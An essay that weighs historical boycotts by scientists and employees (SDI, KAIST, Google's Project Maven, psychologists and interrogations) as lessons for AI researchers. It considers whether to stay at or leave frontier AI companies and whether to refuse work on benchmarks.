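The pledge did not leave SDI short of researchers. The same article reports that in early 1986 researchers sent the SDI office 3,000 unsolicited proposals, of which it could afford to fund only 10%. The office could have lost 90% of these applicants and still spent all the money, though perhaps on weaker work. Its chief scientist, James Ionson, predicted that the pledge would have no impact and said most of the signers worked in fields that SDI didn't need.

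The effect on Congress is harder to judge. The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* says Congress cut the funding request for 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and would probably cut the next one from $5.4 billion to $3.9 billion or less. Kogut, one of the pledge's organisers, says in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign convinced many members of Congress. Science for the People (1988) subtitled an article on the boycott "How scientists are stopping SDI".

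But spending was still growing, though more slowly than Reagan wanted. Congress had other reasons to hold it back, including technical studies that cast doubt on whether the weapons would work and a dispute over whether the tests would break a 1972 arms treaty. Members could have heard the same doubts from scientists who had not joined the boycott. The boycott may have drawn more attention to those doubts, because thousands of physicists were turning down money to express them.

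Some who signed the pledge to refuse SDI money weren't giving up much. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* asks whether a graduate student who had no plans to apply for the money would mislead people by signing. It also observes that physicists could have refused the money silently if refusing it had been the only point. A pledge against writing benchmarks would raise the same question, since a company loses nothing when a historian it never planned to hire refuses to work for it. That historian's signature should be presented as evidence of an opinion.

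Large boycotts can also put pressure on colleagues who disagree. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina had deep concerns about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research. The young mathematicians who told Harris that colleagues deserved shaming for working with AI labs would probably have rejected that advice.

### KAIST and autonomous weapons

A much smaller boycott got a quick response. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott organised by Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

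The president gave this assurance almost immediately, and the researchers called off the boycott within a week.

The researchers had named one condition for ending the boycott, and KAIST could meet it with a short statement. KAIST also depended on its reputation among researchers like those boycotting it, and it couldn't hire replacements for the world's best-known AI researchers.

However, KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott got a public promise but didn't change what the centre did. If it was false, outsiders had no good way to find out, and the centre stayed open. Outsiders also have no good way to check a developer's promise not to train on a benchmark.

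### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building technology for war. About a dozen employees reportedly resigned.

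In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though not all military work. The protest is probably the clearest success among these cases, because the company gave up a real contract. The petition came from people Google needed and would have struggled to replace all at once, and the resignations made the threat of further losses more believable. Bad publicity also put pressure on Google, but much of it came from the employees' protest.

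The protest changed Google's conduct but did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors. In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Similar events later took place at other companies. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged Google and OpenAI to resist similar pressure, but that both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

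Few protesters go as far as resigning. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. At Google, 3,000 people signed the letter against Project Maven and a dozen resigned, which is 0.4% of the number who signed. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because Maven analysed video and didn't fire weapons, the survey also counted threats to resign, and only 17% of the researchers contacted answered it. Still, a company deciding whether to take a threat seriously will look at how many people have left before.

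### Psychologists and military interrogations

The experience of American psychologists is a warning about staying engaged. After the September 2001 attacks, the US military used psychologists to advise interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, where some prisoners suffered severe abuse. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that psychologists could ethically do this work. The association's leaders argued that psychologists would help keep interrogations safe, legal, ethical and effective. Six of the task force's nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

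In 2006 the main American associations of doctors and psychiatrists told their members not to participate directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would rely on psychologists instead. One profession's refusal therefore had little effect while a similar profession was willing to help.

In 2015 David Hoffman, a lawyer the American Psychological Association had hired to investigate, reported that its officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the ethical rules loose. He found that a main motive was to please the department, an important employer of psychologists. Some of the military psychologists he criticised disputed his findings. After the report, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations, and the military stopped using them in interrogations at Guantánamo. President Obama had already restricted interrogation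 methods, so the ban came too late to prevent the worst abuses.

Yet one of the best examples of voice, or objecting from the inside, also comes from Guantánamo. In 2002 Michael Gelles, a psychologist with the Navy's investigative service, raised concerns about how interrogators were treating prisoners, based on evidence an outsider would not have seen. His concerns reached Alberto Mora, the Navy's chief lawyer, who threatened in January 2003 to put his own objections in writing. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld suspended the harshest methods the same day, though he approved a new list a few months later.

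Gelles and Mora objected to particular methods and were willing to create a record that could embarrass their superiors. The association's leaders kept their access by avoiding confrontation. Perhaps no amount of pressure from psychologists would have made much difference, since the government's lawyers had approved harsh methods and other people could carry them out.

### Staying at an AI company, or leaving

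Employees of AI companies argued about the same choice for much of 2026. In late July, some of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. By September there were more than 1,300.

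They asked the government because slowing down alone is risky for a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, so they all continue.

The letter's signatories didn't say they would stop work if nothing happened. They also weren't opposing their employers on this point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and OpenAI issued a supporting statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, so the companies' support doesn't show that the letter changed their minds. The letter may have made a slowdown easier for politicians to discuss, but by early December no American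 law required one.

Some employees left, including Joe Benton, who quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes colleagues who felt trapped between continuing, which risked taking part in enormous harm, and stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place. Benton doubted that politicians would restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening, and wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

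Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly on 7 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then backed some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, confirmed that people there believed AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

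Coxon's exit therefore led people who stayed to speak out, and Anthropic could not easily dismiss their statements as the complaints of a disgruntled former employee. But there is no sign that the resignation itself stopped any training, and OpenAI's first pause had come three weeks earlier.

In October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, called on safety-minded employees to quit. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) is addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio grants that there are "real reasons to continue", especially access to information and resources the public lacks. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

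Bengio also founded a nonprofit that these people could join. LawZero aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he says it lacks "time, and people like you". This gives him an interest in the advice, but it also makes the advice better, because a researcher who leaves for a safety nonprofit does useful work there even if the company fills the old job within a week.

### The case for staying

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, gives the opposite advice about jobs in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Halberstadt thinks someone equally talented but less worried about catastrophe will take any job a worried person turns down, so refusing "isn't going to slow down OpenAI one jot."

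On this view, a worried employee can choose research that might still work on much more powerful systems, whereas a replacement would be more likely to patch the current model. Halberstadt also thinks employees have "far more ability to influence decisions on the inside than the outside", and that a coordinated resignation would attract more attention than people not applying in the first place. Halberstadt therefore recommends that people announce in advance what would make them quit, so that friends can hold them to it.

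Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, makes a similar argument about whole companies. He thinks some rivals don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. But other companies might adopt Anthropic's safety measures if those measures are cheap and practical.

One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from Halberstadt's point about replacements, arguing that if someone equally good will do the job, a worried researcher can leave it to them and go to an organisation such as METR, which also struggles to find staff and needs people who care about catastrophe. The commenter doubted that replacements were always equally good, suspecting that some alignment jobs stayed empty or went to weaker candidates. Halberstadt replied that the advice was for people who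 would otherwise take an ordinary programming job, and also admitted having no clear answer to why the same reasoning wouldn't justify working directly on more powerful models.

People who stay also have to speak up, and they have reasons not to. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, sees "a structural pull to overinvest in cosying up with frontier labs". Junior safety researchers, for example, are too cautious about criticising companies. Hirschman noticed a related danger among officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War. The worse the policy became, the more important an official could think it was to stay and prevent something even worse.

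Speaking up can also be risky. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in 2026. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they had followed the working norms of the time, and that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They acknowledge that other versions of events were circulating. If their account is right, the remaining staff became less likely to speak up at a time when more of them needed to.

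Halberstadt's advice to set public red lines is the best answer to these problems. The psychologists' association had no agreed point at which it would withdraw, so each compromise could lead to another. An employee who has publicly promised to leave over a particular action by the company will find that action harder to explain away, and managers will have more reason to believe the threat.

### When refusing affects a benchmark

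Benchmark contributors have less influence than employees in most respects. They have no access to unreleased models and usually no regular contact with decision-makers. But they risk less by refusing, since few depend on benchmark work for a living, and they can set conditions before they start.

How much a refusal hurts the developer depends first on how many other people could do the work. About 13,000 questions passed the first stage of Humanity's Last Exam, and the final version needed only 2,500. The organisers could have lost four-fifths of the 13,000 and still filled the exam, though with less choice and probably more mistakes. One chemist who quietly declined to write a question therefore almost certainly changed nothing. The SDI office, with its 3,000 proposals, was in much the same position.

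Refusing is more likely to have an effect in narrower specialties. Suppose that 40 people can write problems in some field and a benchmark needs ten of them. If 20 refuse separately, the organisers still have twice as many as they need, but if 31 refuse together, only nine are left, and the organisers must lower their standards, offer more money or agree to better terms. The specialists could sign a pledge that takes effect only when 31 people have joined, so that nobody gives up interesting or well-paid work for a boycott too small to succeed.

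A developer might break even this boycott by offering more money. At $1,000 each, 300 problems cost $300,000. Paying ten times as much would cost $3 million, or 0.3% of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on training environments in a year. Specialists who object to low pay might accept, and would have good reason to. The boycott would then depend on whether enough specialists refused because they feared a catastrophe.

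Developers can also buy tasks from companies such as Mercor or generate them with software. Refusal is therefore weakest in programming, where SWE-smith produced about 50,000 tasks by breaking existing code. It is stronger where an expert has to judge the answer, as with the proofs in First Proof, but AI systems are learning to do some of that checking too. A boycott that would cause a developer serious trouble this year may be only a minor inconvenience next year, so specialists who want to bargain have reason to do so soon.

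A refusal that nobody hears about can influence people only through the loss of the researcher's work. If a mathematician doesn't reply to an invitation, the organiser may assume she was busy. If she replies that she would contribute as long as no developer holds the answers, the organiser learns what it would take to recruit her. If 30 colleagues publish the same condition, journalists and funders learn it too.

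For a refusal to work, its condition has to be something the other side can grant. KAIST could satisfy its critics with a promise, and Epoch AI promised better disclosure within weeks of the complaints about FrontierMath. Both concessions were easy to make. ARC Prize Foundation set a more demanding condition, declining to run its private tests on Claude Fable 5 unless it could do so without handing over the questions. A company that wants to advertise an ARC score has some reason to agree to that, but no benchmark is valuable enough to make a developer give up building more powerful models.

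Objectors can still use refusal as the SDI physicists did, to show politicians that experts oppose the project. Whether a developer can find replacements matters less for this purpose. A pledge by most of the leading researchers in a field would be news even if the benchmark went ahead without them, and it would make it harder for the developer to use their profession's prestige. The signers would have to be honest about how many of them had ever been likely to contribute, or a company could answer as Ionson did.

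Outside evaluators such as METR depend on companies for access, but they are also short of specialists, so a researcher's refusal to help may hurt them far more than it would hurt a developer with a large budget. A researcher who boycotts everyone connected with the industry could make very little difference to how fast companies build AI, while leaving outsiders less able to find out what those companies have built.
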